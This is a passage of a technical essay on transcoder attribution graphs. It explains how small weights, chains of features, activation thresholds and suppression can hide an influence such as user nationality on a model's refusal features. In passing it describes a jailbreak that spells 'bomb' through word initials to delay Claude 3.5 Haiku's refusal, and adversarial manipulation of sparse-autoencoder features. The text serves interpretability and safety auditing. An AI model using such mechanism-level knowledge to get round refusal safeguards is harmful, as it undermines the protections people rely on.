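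The result depends on the signs. If each contribution is equally likely to be +0.01 or −0.01, independently of the others, most of them cancel. The typical size of the sum is then

0.01 × √200 ≈ 0.14

and B stays off. To exceed 1.5, more than 175 of the 200 contributions would have to be positive, and the chance of that is less than one in 10²⁸. The weights themselves are fixed, of course. What varies at random is which features an input turns on, and therefore which of the fixed signs enter the sum.

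Real inputs probably lie between full agreement and full independence. If ρ is the correlation between any two contributions, the typical size of a sum of n of them is

0.01 × √(n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

For 200 sources and a correlation of 0.1, this gives 0.65, more than four times the value for independent signs. The gap widens as the number of sources grows. With 800 sources, contributions with independent signs typically sum to 0.28, while contributions that all have the same sign sum to 8.

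Under ordinary training, each feature of a standard transcoder is typically slightly sensitive to many earlier features, and these weak connections can have a large effect in total. This is one reason some researchers train transcoders to have few connections.

### Concepts split over many features

Signs agree most naturally when the sources are parts of a single concept that the transcoder has divided among many features, which researchers call feature splitting. If these features stand for nearly the same thing, their decoder vectors are likely to have a component in common. Write c for that common component and r_i for the rest of feature i's decoder vector. The weight from feature i to B is then

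V_iB = c · e_B + r_i · e_B

The term c · e_B is the same for every feature in the group, so its contributions add up even if each one is small, while the other terms may cancel.

Shabalin and Piotrowski describe a prompt on which the model predicts the word "red". One of their transcoders, which keeps only the 64 largest activations at each token, has several features in the same layer that activate most strongly on the token "red". Two of these features draw on nearly the same neurons, and both are active at once. Shabalin and Piotrowski present this single case as weak evidence about how the model represents the concept, but it shows the kind of overlap that makes contributions add up.

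Ameisen and colleagues often find many features with similar roles in one attribution graph. They regard them as partial contributors to a mechanism and merge them by hand into "supernodes". An edge between two supernodes combines the edges from all the source features. For example, in their graph for a prompt that the model completes with the acronym "DAG", the supernode for saying a word that starts with D contains six features.

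Merging features in this way recovers the combined influence of small weights only if the builder merges them before applying the cut-off. Six features with weights of 0.04 each have a combined weight of 0.24, but a cut-off of 0.05 applied first removes all six edges and leaves nothing to merge.

When a transcoder splits a concept into several features, their contributions add up only if several of them are active on the same input. For example, one feature might respond to the name of a country, another to the phrase "I come from", and a third to a mention of a local city. If the transcoder instead had one feature for Brazilian users, another for Nigerian users, and so on, usually only one would be active, and its small weight would act alone.

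Separate concepts that tend to occur together might also push B the same way, but the research on this is divided. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that small networks can arrange correlated features so that their interference reinforces the signal. This happened in networks that had few dimensions or were trained with a penalty on large weights, and words with related meanings ended up close together. But Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found that a small classifier placed features that always occurred in pairs at right angles, which minimises interference between them. They call it an open question whether networks filter interference out or use it. Until researchers settle that, the developer has no good reason to assume the small contributions to B have independent signs,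 even on ordinary text.

### Inputs chosen by an adversary

An adversary can look for an input on which the signs agree. The idea goes back to research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that a simple sum is enough to make such attacks possible. Take a model that multiplies n inputs by weights of average size m and adds up the results. If the attacker changes each input by a small amount ε, always in the direction of its weight's sign, the output rises by

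ε × m × n

No single input has changed by more than ε, but the total grows with the number of inputs. With ε = 1, m = 0.01 and n = 200, the total is 2.0, as in the example above.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" demonstrated the effect on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier's error rate was 1.6% on normal images. Shifting each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, in the direction that did the most damage, raised it to 99%.

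Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so they reveal little about how a network handles adversarial changes. A larger network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images. Training it on images with random noise left that error rate at 86% to 90%, depending on the type of noise, whereas training on adversarial images reduced it to 17.9%.

Goodfellow and colleagues went further and proposed that deep networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that networks switched between linear pieces more often along the direction of an attack than along a random direction, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. This is a serious objection to the theory as an account of whole networks, but it does not affect the 200-source example, because a feature's pre-activation is an exact sum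 as long as attention and normalisation stay fixed.

Recent work connects adversarial examples to superposition. Stevinson and colleagues write the readout of a feature as its own activation plus the activation of every other feature times the overlap between the two directions. On natural inputs most of these terms are zero because few features are active, but an attacker can choose an input that activates combinations of features never found in natural data. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, add that networks learn negative biases that suppress ordinary interference. These biases work only while the total interference stays within its usual range, and an attacker can push it beyond that range by coordinating many small activations.

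Both groups tested the idea by varying the amount of superposition. Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks to pick the class with the most evidence while compressing the classes into fewer dimensions. The most damaging changes they derived from the overlaps closely matched the attacks that a standard search found, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 is a perfect match). When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any strength they tried.

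In image classifiers with ten classes, the overlaps also predicted how an attack affected classes it did not target. An attack that made one network mistake a truck for a car, for instance, also suppressed "horse" and amplified "ship". The correlation was 0.89 when the classes had to fit into two dimensions and 0.16 when they could use ten.

Gorton and Lewis studied a toy network that stores 100 features in 20 dimensions. The network became more vulnerable to adversarial attacks as they increased superposition, and training it on adversarial examples reduced superposition. Normal inputs activated few features with little interference between them, while adversarial inputs activated many interfering features at once. They found indirect evidence of the same relationship in ResNet18, an image classifier, but could not vary its superposition directly.

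Networks can reduce this kind of interference, but they may lose features in the process. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) built a dataset with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Training on adversarial examples made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features, whose interference was the most harmful.

It is uncertain how far these results carry over to the developer's graph. They come from toy networks and image classifiers, where an attacker can adjust every input value slightly. A user of a language model must choose whole tokens and so has much coarser control over the features. Stevinson and colleagues also stress that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for such attacks, so other weaknesses may matter more in a given model. Still, these results make it unsafe to assume that many small contributions that cancel on typical inputs will cancel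 on every input.

### One feature or one concept

In the example, suppose A is one of the 200 sources and supplies 0.01 of the 2.0 that B receives. If the developer switches A off, B's pre-activation falls to 1.99 and B stays on. By this intervention test, A does not switch B on, so leaving out the edge is fair for this one feature on this input.

The same is true of each of the other 199 features, but it is not true of all of them together. B stays on if the developer switches off any 49 of them, because that leaves 1.51. With 50 off, the pre-activation is exactly 1.5, which does not exceed the threshold, and B turns off. No single feature is necessary, though every group of 50 is. (On an input where only 151 of the sources are active, each of them is necessary, A included.)

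Whether A "drives" B therefore depends on what A refers to. If A is one unit of a transcoder, it does not drive B on this input. If A is the concept of nationality, the answer depends on how many of the active features represent it. Switching off 30 nationality features would leave 1.70 and keep B on, but switching off 60 would leave 1.40 and turn B off. The number of features that represent the concept depends partly on the transcoder's size, so using a larger transcoder could make the edges from nationality to B disappear without any change in the original model.

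The developer's question, whether users' nationality affects refusals, is about the concept. To answer it, they would have to identify all the features that represent nationality and add up their contributions before comparing the total with any cut-off. If 60 features contribute 0.01 each, the total is 0.60, twelve times the cut-off, yet the graph shows none of their edges.

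## Influence through chains of intermediate features

Suppose the developer adds up the direct weights from every nationality feature to B and finds that even the total is negligible. Nationality could still affect B indirectly, by changing other features that in turn change B. The second premise excludes this possibility. To check that premise, the developer has to add up the effects of every chain of features from nationality to B, and for a linear network there is an exact formula for this sum.

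### The sum over all paths

In a linear network, every feature's activation equals its pre-activation, with no threshold, and attention and normalisation stay fixed. V is the table of virtual weights, and its entry V_AB, in row A and column B, is the weight from feature A to feature B. Raising A by one unit changes B directly by V_AB. It also changes each intermediate feature M by V_AM, which in turn changes B by V_AM × V_MB.

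Adding up these products over every possible M gives the entry for A and B in V², the table multiplied by itself. In the same way, V³ covers the paths with two intermediate features. Hence

total influence = V + V² + V³ + …

A feature can feed only features in later layers, so the graph has no cycles and the series ends. In a network with L layers, a path has at most L − 1 steps, so V^L and all higher powers are zero. The sum equals (I − V)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix, so computing it doesn't require listing every path.

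Suppose A feeds M with a weight of 0.5, M feeds B with 0.8, and A feeds B directly with 0.06. The matrix of direct weights, V, then has three nonzero entries. V² has only one, 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, for the path from A to B through M, and V³ is zero. Summing these matrices gives A a total influence on B of 0.06 + 0.40 = 0.46 per unit, almost eight times the direct weight. With B's bias at −1 and its threshold at 0.5, as before, raising A from 0 to 5 takes B's pre-activation from −1 to 1.30 and turns B on. The direct path alone would raise it only to −0.70, leaving B off.

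With a cut-off of 0.1, the graph omits the edge from A to B but includes the edges from A to M and from M to B, so anyone who follows the edges will find the chain. But this depends on how M is scaled. If M's activations were ten times smaller, the weight into M would be 0.05 and the weight out of it would be 8. The product would still be 0.40, and A's total influence on B would still be 0.46, but the edge from A to M would also fall below the cut-off, and the graph would show no edges out of A.

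### Twelve layers of tiny weights

Many weak chains could also add up. For example, A could be in the first of twelve layers and B in the last, with m features in each of the ten layers between them. Every weight from a feature to one in a later layer could be 0.001, including the direct weight from A to B. A path either passes through one of the m features in each intermediate layer or skips that layer, so there are (1 + m)^10 paths from A to B.

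A path through k intermediate features contributes 0.001 multiplied by itself k + 1 times. Longer paths contribute less individually, but there are more of them. If all the weights are positive, each intermediate layer multiplies the total by 1 + 0.001m:

total influence = 0.001 × (1 + 0.001m)^10

Now suppose that each weight is +0.001 or −0.001 at random, independently of the others. Any two paths differ in at least one weight, so their contributions are uncorrelated, and the typical size of the total is the square root of the sum of their squares:

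typical size = 0.001 × (1 + 0.000001m)^5

| Features per layer (m) | Number of paths | Total if all signs agree | Typical size with random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 0.0026 | 0.00100 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 × 10³⁰ | 1.02 | 0.00101 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 × 10⁴⁰ | 26 million | 0.00105 |

With 10,000 features per layer, the same 10⁴⁰ paths can make A's influence enormous or leave it barely larger than the direct weight, so one can't judge A's influence from the number of paths without also knowing their signs.

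One also has to know how many features can respond. An inactive feature passes nothing on unless the change in A is enough to switch it on. In the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied, the average of 88 active features per token works out at about five per layer. With m = 5, the total in the example is only 0.00105 even if every sign agrees. (Attention can bring in features from other tokens, so the true number may be higher.)

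Five features per layer are enough, though, if the weights are larger. Suppose every weight is just under 0.1, the cut-off used earlier, so that the graph has no edges. If all signs agree, the total is about 0.1 × 1.5^10, or 5.8 per unit of A. With random signs, it is typically about 0.13. The result depends on the weight multiplied by the number of responding features. The direct path dominates when this product is well below one divided by the number of layers, and the long paths dominate when it is well above that and the signs agree.

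A total of 26 million could not occur in a working model, because the activity would explode. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, study this kind of growth in residual networks, where each block of layers adds its output to a running sum, as in a transformer. They expand the network's output into terms that pass through no block, one block, two blocks and so on. The number of terms grows as 2^n for n blocks, and they argue that this is why very deep residual networks have needed normalisation. Multiplying each block's output by 1/n limits the growth, and this let them train networks with thousands of layers without normalisation.

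The twelve-layer example with m = 100 behaves like a network scaled by 1/n. Each of the ten intermediate layers increases the running total by a tenth, so the total grows by a factor of 2.6. With more layers and the same rule, the factor would never exceed 2.72. But Dherin and Munn found that networks scaled by 1/n performed worse than normalised ones, and that scaling by 1/√n recovered much or all of the difference. With 1/√n scaling, the total can grow by a factor of about 16 over ten layers if their contributions all agree in sign.

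A network whose total output stays moderate can still contain a strong chain from feature A to feature B, so stable overall activity is also weak evidence about the influence between any one pair of features. The formula for linear networks is no longer exact in a nonlinear network. There, the terms of the expansion contain derivatives of the later blocks, which depend on the input, so a path no longer has one fixed strength.

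### Do long paths matter in practice?

There is a long-standing argument that long chains mostly don't carry much influence. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) studied an image classifier with 54 residual blocks in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. Data can enter or skip each block, which gives 2^54 paths, and more than 95% of these go through 19 to 35 blocks. The researchers sampled single paths of each length and measured the gradient passed back along them, which is how strongly the classifier's error responds to a small change at the start of the path.

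The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks in the path. After accounting for the number of paths of each length, Veit and colleagues found that almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. They then trained a new network using only a random subset of 23 blocks at each step, so most paths in use were short. Its error rate of 5.96% was not significantly different from the 6.10% of the network trained in full.

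They also deleted blocks from trained networks. Removing any one block usually made no noticeable difference, although it halves the number of paths. In an older design without skip connections, where the only path goes through every layer, deleting one layer reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. The residual network's performance fell only slightly when up to ten blocks were removed, but severely when twenty were.

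This is good evidence that a huge number of long paths can contribute very little. But it concerns whole blocks in an image classifier, and a path through a block combines all the routes through that block's units. A strong chain of particular features could exist without affecting these averages much.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) reached a similar conclusion for transformers by a different argument in *Attention is not all you need*. They wrote the output of an attention-only network as a sum over sequences of attention heads. They proved that without skip connections, the differences between tokens vanish extremely fast as layers are added. Since skip connections make short paths available, they inferred that networks with skip connections rely heavily on those paths.

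In Dong and colleagues' analysis, a long path loses the differences between tokens, but not necessarily the whole signal. It could still raise feature B by the same amount at every token, which would give a developer as much reason to worry as an effect on one token. Dong and colleagues also found that MLP layers counteract the loss.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested this more directly in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, mainly using Llama 3.1 70B, a large open model from Meta. On ten school maths problems, they skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the outputs of all later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed these outputs considerably, but skipping one in the second half changed them little, even though the second-half layers were just as important for the model's predictions. The second-half layers seem to refine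 the prediction largely independently of each other. They also had almost no effect on what the model computed at later tokens.

Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest change over all tokens and prompts, so a low value is stronger evidence of weak influence than a low average would be. If A and B are both in the second half of such a model, long chains between them are probably weak, at least on maths problems. If A is in the first half, the experiment gives no reason to expect weak chains, because layers there appear to build on each other.

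A second experiment subtracted a layer's output from the input of each later layer without letting the resulting changes spread, which isolates direct effects. At later tokens, few links were strong, and those did not always join neighbouring layers. This suggests that chains in transformers may consist of a few strong steps more often than of many weak ones, although whole layers are too coarse to show what single features do.

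### Path lengths in feature graphs

Paths in feature graphs are short but usually indirect. Ameisen and colleagues found that paths, weighted by their estimated influence, averaged 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with ordinary ones. Even the shorter paths therefore pass through between one and two intermediate features on average, so looking only for a direct edge misses a common kind of influence.

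Part of the difference comes from the chains of similar features that cross-layer transcoders merge. The signs along a path through such a chain are probably not random, since features for the same concept tend to reinforce each other. On the prompt about Zagreb and Copenhagen, the researchers saw Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then strengthened each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph does not show this exchange, and the researchers acknowledge that if the original model works this way, the graph is unfaithful to it.

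*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows a more serious version of the problem in a two-layer network that computes whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. The researchers set the weights by hand, so they knew that the first layer compares the inputs within each pair and the second layer combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the network's outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. Instead, its first-layer features acted as a lookup table, detecting combinations of inputs and writing the final answer directly. An ordinary transcoder recovered the second layer's step of combining the results.

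The training penalty favours shortcuts because it increases less when an already active feature writes to more layers than when another feature activates later on. The evidence from real models is weaker because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders had similar numbers throughout. The researchers say this fits their theory but does not prove it.

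A shortcut of this kind can remove an edge that the developer cares about. Suppose that in the original model, the phrase "I'm from Brazil" activates a representation of nationality, which then promotes declining. A cross-layer transcoder could connect the phrase's features directly to the declining feature B and give the nationality feature A no weight to B. The developer would then find neither an edge nor a chain from A to B, even though the original model uses its representation of nationality to promote declining.

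### Ranking influence along paths

To rank features by their influence along all paths, Ameisen and colleagues use a sum of the same form as the one for linear networks. They start with an attribution graph and take the absolute value of every edge. They then divide the edges into each node by their total, so that these add up to 1. Writing S for the resulting table of shares,

influence = S + S² + S³ + …

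An entry in this indirect influence matrix can be read as a probability. The entry for A's influence on B is the chance that a random walk backwards from B passes through A, if each step chooses an incoming edge with probability equal to that edge's share. The entry therefore can't exceed 1, however large A's actual effect is.

In the twelve-layer example, A is the only source, so every backward walk ends at A. A's influence score is therefore 1 in every case in the table, whether the total influence is 0.001 or 26 million. The score can also understate a feature's influence. Suppose one feature adds 10 to B's pre-activation, another subtracts 10, and A adds 0.3. A's share is 0.3 out of 20.3, or about 1.5%, but the two large contributions cancel, leaving only A's 0.3. The matrix ranks influence on a prompt but does not bound it. A bound would need the absolute values without the normalisation.

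Influence scores, which count chains as well as direct edges, rank features fairly well by their effect on the output. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in turn and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Influence scores predicted these changes best, ahead of each feature's direct edges to the output, and activation alone predicted them worst. If chains contributed little, adding them to the direct edges should not have improved the predictions.

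The rank correlation of 0.72 mentioned earlier comes from a similar test on pairs of features. It is encouraging evidence about chains, but weaker than it looks, for reasons that the researchers partly explain themselves:

- They held the MLP outputs fixed over three layers, starting at the layer the feature reads from, which overwrites at least some of the knock-on effects within that range.
- With attention patterns fixed, the experiment is almost bound to confirm direct effects, so some of the agreement says nothing about chains.
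- They compared absolute values, so the correlation does not show whether the graph predicts if one feature raises or lowers another.

Predictions also become less reliable along longer chains. When the group disturbed the replacement model and the original model in the same way, with attention patterns fixed, the changes were reasonably similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences compounded over the following layers, more in the size of the changes than in their direction. The total influence that the developer calculates over many steps in the replacement model may therefore be far from the total in the original.

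### When opposing paths stop cancelling

Long paths can also be harmless because they cancel. There is evidence that transformers contain many opposing paths. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues compared the direction of each layer's output with the stream it was added to. Over much of the first half, the layers tended to write against what was already there, which suggests that they were erasing it. From about the middle onwards, they tended to strengthen it. (The researchers caution that this reading is less certain if features are in superposition.)

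Switching off parts of a model reveals the same kind of opposition. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one layer of attention heads from a language model, a later layer appeared to take over its function. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested individual heads, including those of the open model Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training text. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, then compared the head's direct effect on the score of the correct next token with the total change in that score.

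In one example, a head adds 0.5 to the score directly, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2 because later components make up the other 0.3. The head's direct influence is therefore +0.5, and its indirect influence through later components is −0.3. Measurements showed this kind of partial compensation for many heads in later layers.

The compensation was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. It was almost absent on some tokens and exceeded the original effect on others, so that the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda traced part of the compensation to small sets of neurons that erase what earlier components wrote, and found that the neurons involved differ between prompts. They attribute perhaps 30% of the compensation to normalisation, which the path sum treats as fixed. Attention heads aren't transcoder features, but these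 results are the best available evidence that a cancellation seen on some inputs may not hold on others.

In a linear network, the path sum is the same for every input, so two paths that cancel on one input cancel on all of them. In a real model, a path carries a change only while the features along it can respond. Which paths carry a change therefore depends on the input, and two paths may cancel on some inputs but not others.

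Suppose the direct weight from A to B is exactly zero, but A reaches B through two intermediate features. One represents foreign travellers and carries an influence of 0.5 × 0.8 = +0.40. The other represents immigration advice and carries an influence of 0.5 × (−0.8) = −0.40. On most inputs, raising A to 5 adds 2.0 to B through the first feature and subtracts 2.0 through the second, so B does not change. But if another feature suppresses the immigration-advice feature strongly enough to keep it off, only the positive path remains. Raising A to 5 then raises B's pre-activation from −1 to 1.0, and B turns on.

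Before seeing such a message, the developer would find no edge from A to B in the graph and no test in which changing A changes B, and these two findings would seem to support each other. The graph would still show the two strong chains, but switching off their features one at a time may not reveal them in a real model. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that switching off a single cross-layer feature had no effect in most cases, because other features compensated. On average, only about 185 features had any measurable effect in Gemma 2 2B, and about 255 in Llama 3.2 1B.

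## How activation thresholds hide and release influence

The sum over paths assumes that every feature passes on whatever reaches it. A real feature passes on nothing until its pre-activation exceeds its threshold, so the same contribution from A can have no effect on one input and activate B on another. The developer's third premise was that thresholds do not magnify A's effect, and whether that is true depends partly on the activation function.

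### From 0 to 1.005

Suppose B has a threshold of 1 and a pre-activation of 0.995 without A, and A adds 0.01, raising it to 1.005. With JumpReLU, B's activation goes from 0 to 1.005, a change about a hundred times what A added. With ReLU, whose threshold is zero, B would already be on, and its activation would rise only from 0.995 to 1.005. If B's bias were lower by 1, the ReLU would also turn on at this point, but its activation would rise only from 0 to 0.005.

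A contribution of 0.01 can never change a ReLU feature by more than 0.01, so a chain of ReLU features can't multiply a change by more than the product of its weights. With JumpReLU, no fixed multiple of the weight limits the effect, because the output jumps at the threshold. If B's pre-activation were 0.99995, a contribution of 0.0001 would turn B on and raise its output from 0 to about 1, which is 10,000 times the contribution. The change in B can't exceed its threshold plus the contribution, but lowering the cut-off for edges barely reduces that limit.

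JumpReLU uses a separate threshold to remove false activations without shrinking correct ones. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that JumpReLU measures a feature's strength from a point below this threshold, and the distance between the two produces the jump.

The jump also makes the thresholds hard to train. *Gemma Scope* (2024) explains that the training loss is flat almost everywhere as a function of the thresholds, so ordinary gradients don't show which way to move them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate the gradient from pre-activations in a narrow band around each threshold. B's final threshold therefore depends partly on the width of that band, which the researchers choose.

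The original model has no such jump, because its MLP layers are continuous functions. When a tiny change in the stream turns B on, the transcoder's output jumps but the MLP's output hardly moves, so the reconstruction error must jump the opposite way. Later features in the replacement model receive the full jump, but B's switching on may mostly change how the original model is described, not what it computes. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. In most of their scenarios, tiny adversarial changes to the input could manipulate the features without notably affecting the model's own activations. A developer who sees B flip would therefore need to check whether the model's refusals change as well.

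### Competition for the top k places

Instead of a fixed threshold, some transcoders use TopK, which keeps the k highest-scoring features at each token and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k is 2 and three features in one layer have scores of 2.00, 1.00 and 0.995, where B is the second. If A adds 0.01 to the third feature's score, that feature rises to 1.005 and takes B's place in the top two. B's activation then falls from 1.00 to 0, even though the virtual weight from A to B is zero and B's score hasn't changed.

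This route exists even between features in the same layer, where no virtual weight is possible. Anything in the input that raises A's score can push B out. The developer would have to know the scores of all B's competitors to rule this out.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how close feature scores are near the TopK cutoff. They trained TopK sparse autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and compared the active features before and after GPT-4o paraphrased a text. The gap between the last feature selected and the first one rejected was below 0.01 in about 10% of examples with k at 32, and in 54% with k at 128. In those cases, a contribution of 0.01 would be enough to swap the two features. The swap sometimes has no effect, because at high k the last scores are often negative and a ReLU then sets them to zero.

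Stability fell most for features that fired on 0.5% to 5% of inputs. Averaged over three dictionary sizes, their chance of staying active under a paraphrase fell from 64.5% to 49.7% as k rose from 32 to 128, while reconstruction improved. So a transcoder that reproduces the model more accurately can have less stable features.

Replacing TopK with a fixed threshold after training removes the competition between features but leaves the jump at the threshold. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that the fixed threshold worked as well as TopK when it left fewer features active than in training, and worse otherwise.

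### Joint conditions

Even without a discontinuity, a threshold can make A's effect on B depend on another feature. In the running example, A at an activation of 5 adds 0.30 to the pre-activation of B, which has a bias of −1 and a threshold of 0.5. Feature C, which detects a mention of weapons, has a weight of 0.94 to B. If C is off, B's pre-activation is −0.70 with A and −1 without it, so B is off either way. If C's activation is 2, B's pre-activation is 1.18 with A and 0.88 without it, so B is on either way. But if C's activation is 1.4, B's pre-activation is 0.616 with A and 0.316 without it, so B turns on only with A.

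This happens only when C's activation is between about 1.28 and 1.60. A developer could test A on harmless requests and on requests plainly about weapons, and find in both cases that nationality makes no difference to whether B is on. The difference would appear only in ambiguous requests, such as a question about buying a hunting knife.

A network can also use thresholds to compute joint conditions outright. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, build circuits from the fact that, for inputs that are either 0 or 1,

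ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise

Neither input has any effect while the other is absent, although both weights are large enough to activate the feature together. Claude 3.5 Haiku's behaviour can also depend on a joint condition. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the model refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed, but will write one for either substance alone.

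Direct connections can't produce every combination, however. Ameisen and colleagues derive a constraint that applies when each input adds a fixed amount to a feature's pre-activation. Suppose B is on for Brazilians asking about visas and for Nigerians asking about chemistry. Then it must also be on for Brazilians asking about chemistry, Nigerians asking about visas, or both. These two cases have the same total pre-activation as the original two, so at least one must exceed the threshold. A developer can therefore draw some conclusions about untested combinations. But the constraint need not hold if an intermediate feature responds to one particular combination, as the lookup-table features do when a model adds numbers.

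### Routes through features that are off

An intermediate feature can stay off throughout testing and still provide a route for influence. Suppose feature M has a threshold of 2 and no bias, and feature A feeds into it with a weight of 0.2. When A is at 5, it adds 1.0 to M's input. Other features add at most 0.8 on the tested prompts, so M's input never exceeds 1.8 and M stays off.

On an untested prompt, another feature adds 1.2 to M's pre-activation, raising it to 2.2 and turning M on. M's weight to B is 0.8, so M adds 1.76 to B's pre-activation, taking it from −1 to 0.76, above B's threshold of 0.5. Without A, M would receive only 1.2, and M and B would both stay off. A's indirect effect on B is therefore 1.76 on this prompt and zero on all the tested ones. The sum over paths gives 5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.80 on every prompt, which would leave B off. It therefore overestimates A's effect on the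 tested prompts and underestimates it on this one.

The input-invariant graph does better here, since both weights exceed the cut-off of 0.1. Attribution graphs of the tested prompts omit M because it is inactive. Weighting by coactivation also fails because M's average activation in the tests is zero, which makes the TWERA from M to B zero and the TWERA from A to M undefined.

Lindsey and colleagues came across a route of this sort while studying a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. The prompt spelled "bomb" with the initials of other words and asked how to make one. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the word but did not refuse straight away. Features for making a bomb, which normally activate the "harmful request" features, were not yet active on that word.

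When the researchers activated one of them artificially, at ten times the strength it reached later in the reply, the harmful-request features turned on and the model could refuse immediately. Activating more general bomb features raised the chance of a refusal to 6% at most. The graph for the original prompt did not explain why the refusal failed to start. (The artificial refusal also required attention patterns to change, so the route was not purely one of fixed weights.)

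Finding such features in advance is hard because almost all of a transcoder's features are off on any given prompt. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, or looking for inactive features that would turn on if a single active feature were removed. The second method would not find M on the tested prompts, because M needs more input to turn on there and no feature is suppressing it.

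### Suppression

A can also influence B by keeping it off. If A's weight to B is changed to −0.2 and C is at 2, B's pre-activation without A is 0.88, so B is on. A at 5 subtracts 1.0, which leaves −0.12 and turns B off. If A represents one particular nationality, users of that nationality get an answer where others are refused.

In one well-studied example, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. No such athlete is known, and the model apologised and declined to answer. They traced the reply to a group of "can't answer" features, which receive input from features that fire on almost any conversation between a user and the assistant, so declining appears to be the default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball".

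The researchers tested this by intervening on the known-answer features. When they activated these features in the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport (sometimes chess). When they inhibited them in the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified". *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) had already used sparse autoencoders to find directions that indicate whether a model recognises an entity and that can steer it towards refusing.

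Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and many interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activations. Their account still shows that a search for features that turn declining on can miss the ones that matter. If B is on by default, how the model treats a user depends on which features turn B off.

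### Why coactivation filters delete suppression

TWERA's weakness with inhibition is worst for the strongest suppressing weights. Take two tokens on which C is at 2, with A at 5 on the first and off on the second. B is at 0.88 on the second. Now compare two possible weights from A to B:

| Weight from A to B | B's activation on the first token | TWERA |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.63 | −0.10 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

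Making the weight four times as strong turns B off whenever A is active. A and B are then never active together, so the weight's score falls to zero and the filter deletes it, even though the filter keeps the original weight, which only weakens B.

Two features may never be active together because they are unrelated, or because one suppresses the other. Coactivation is the same in both cases, so a filter that uses it to remove interference weights also removes effective suppression. Ameisen and colleagues expect this to remain a problem for any global analysis that filters by co-occurrence. It also affects one of the more successful uses of global weights, Lindsey and colleagues' search for what feeds Haiku's "harmful request" features. They used TWERA, which is suited to finding what turns a feature on but could easily have missed whatever keeps it off.

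A better score asks what B would have been without A. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner and colleagues note that if one treats each feature's on-or-off state as fixed, a weight into an inactive feature gets no credit at all. They instead subtract the weight's contribution from the pre-activation and apply JumpReLU again. For the weight of −0.2, that means

effect = 0 − JumpReLU(−0.12 + 1.0) = −0.88

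The calculation captures both the suppression and the features that a small positive weight pushes over the activation threshold. But it covers only the inputs in the dataset, and it removes one weight at a time.

### Release

Two suppressing weights in a row have a positive effect. Let R be a feature for routine requests, with an activation of 2 and a threshold of zero. Its weight to B is −1. The rest of B's input, including its bias, is 1.5, so B's pre-activation is −0.5 and B is off. A has no direct weight to B but has a weight of −0.4 to R. At an activation of 5, A removes 2.0 from R's input and turns R off, which raises B's pre-activation to 1.5 and turns B on.

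The developer would have trouble seeing this in an attribution graph. On the input where A releases B, R is off, so it is missing from the graph. A and B both appear but are not connected, and B's activation seems fully explained by its other inputs. If A is always either off or at 5, R is never active at the same time as A or B, so a coactivation filter deletes both weights in the chain.

When the model hallucinates, its "can't answer" features can be suppressed, and weakening that suppression can release them. Asked for a paper by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Several features for known answers and entities were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features that would have made it decline. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the known-answer features strongly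 enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model declined. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model declined without any intervention.

### A newline feature with a small newline weight

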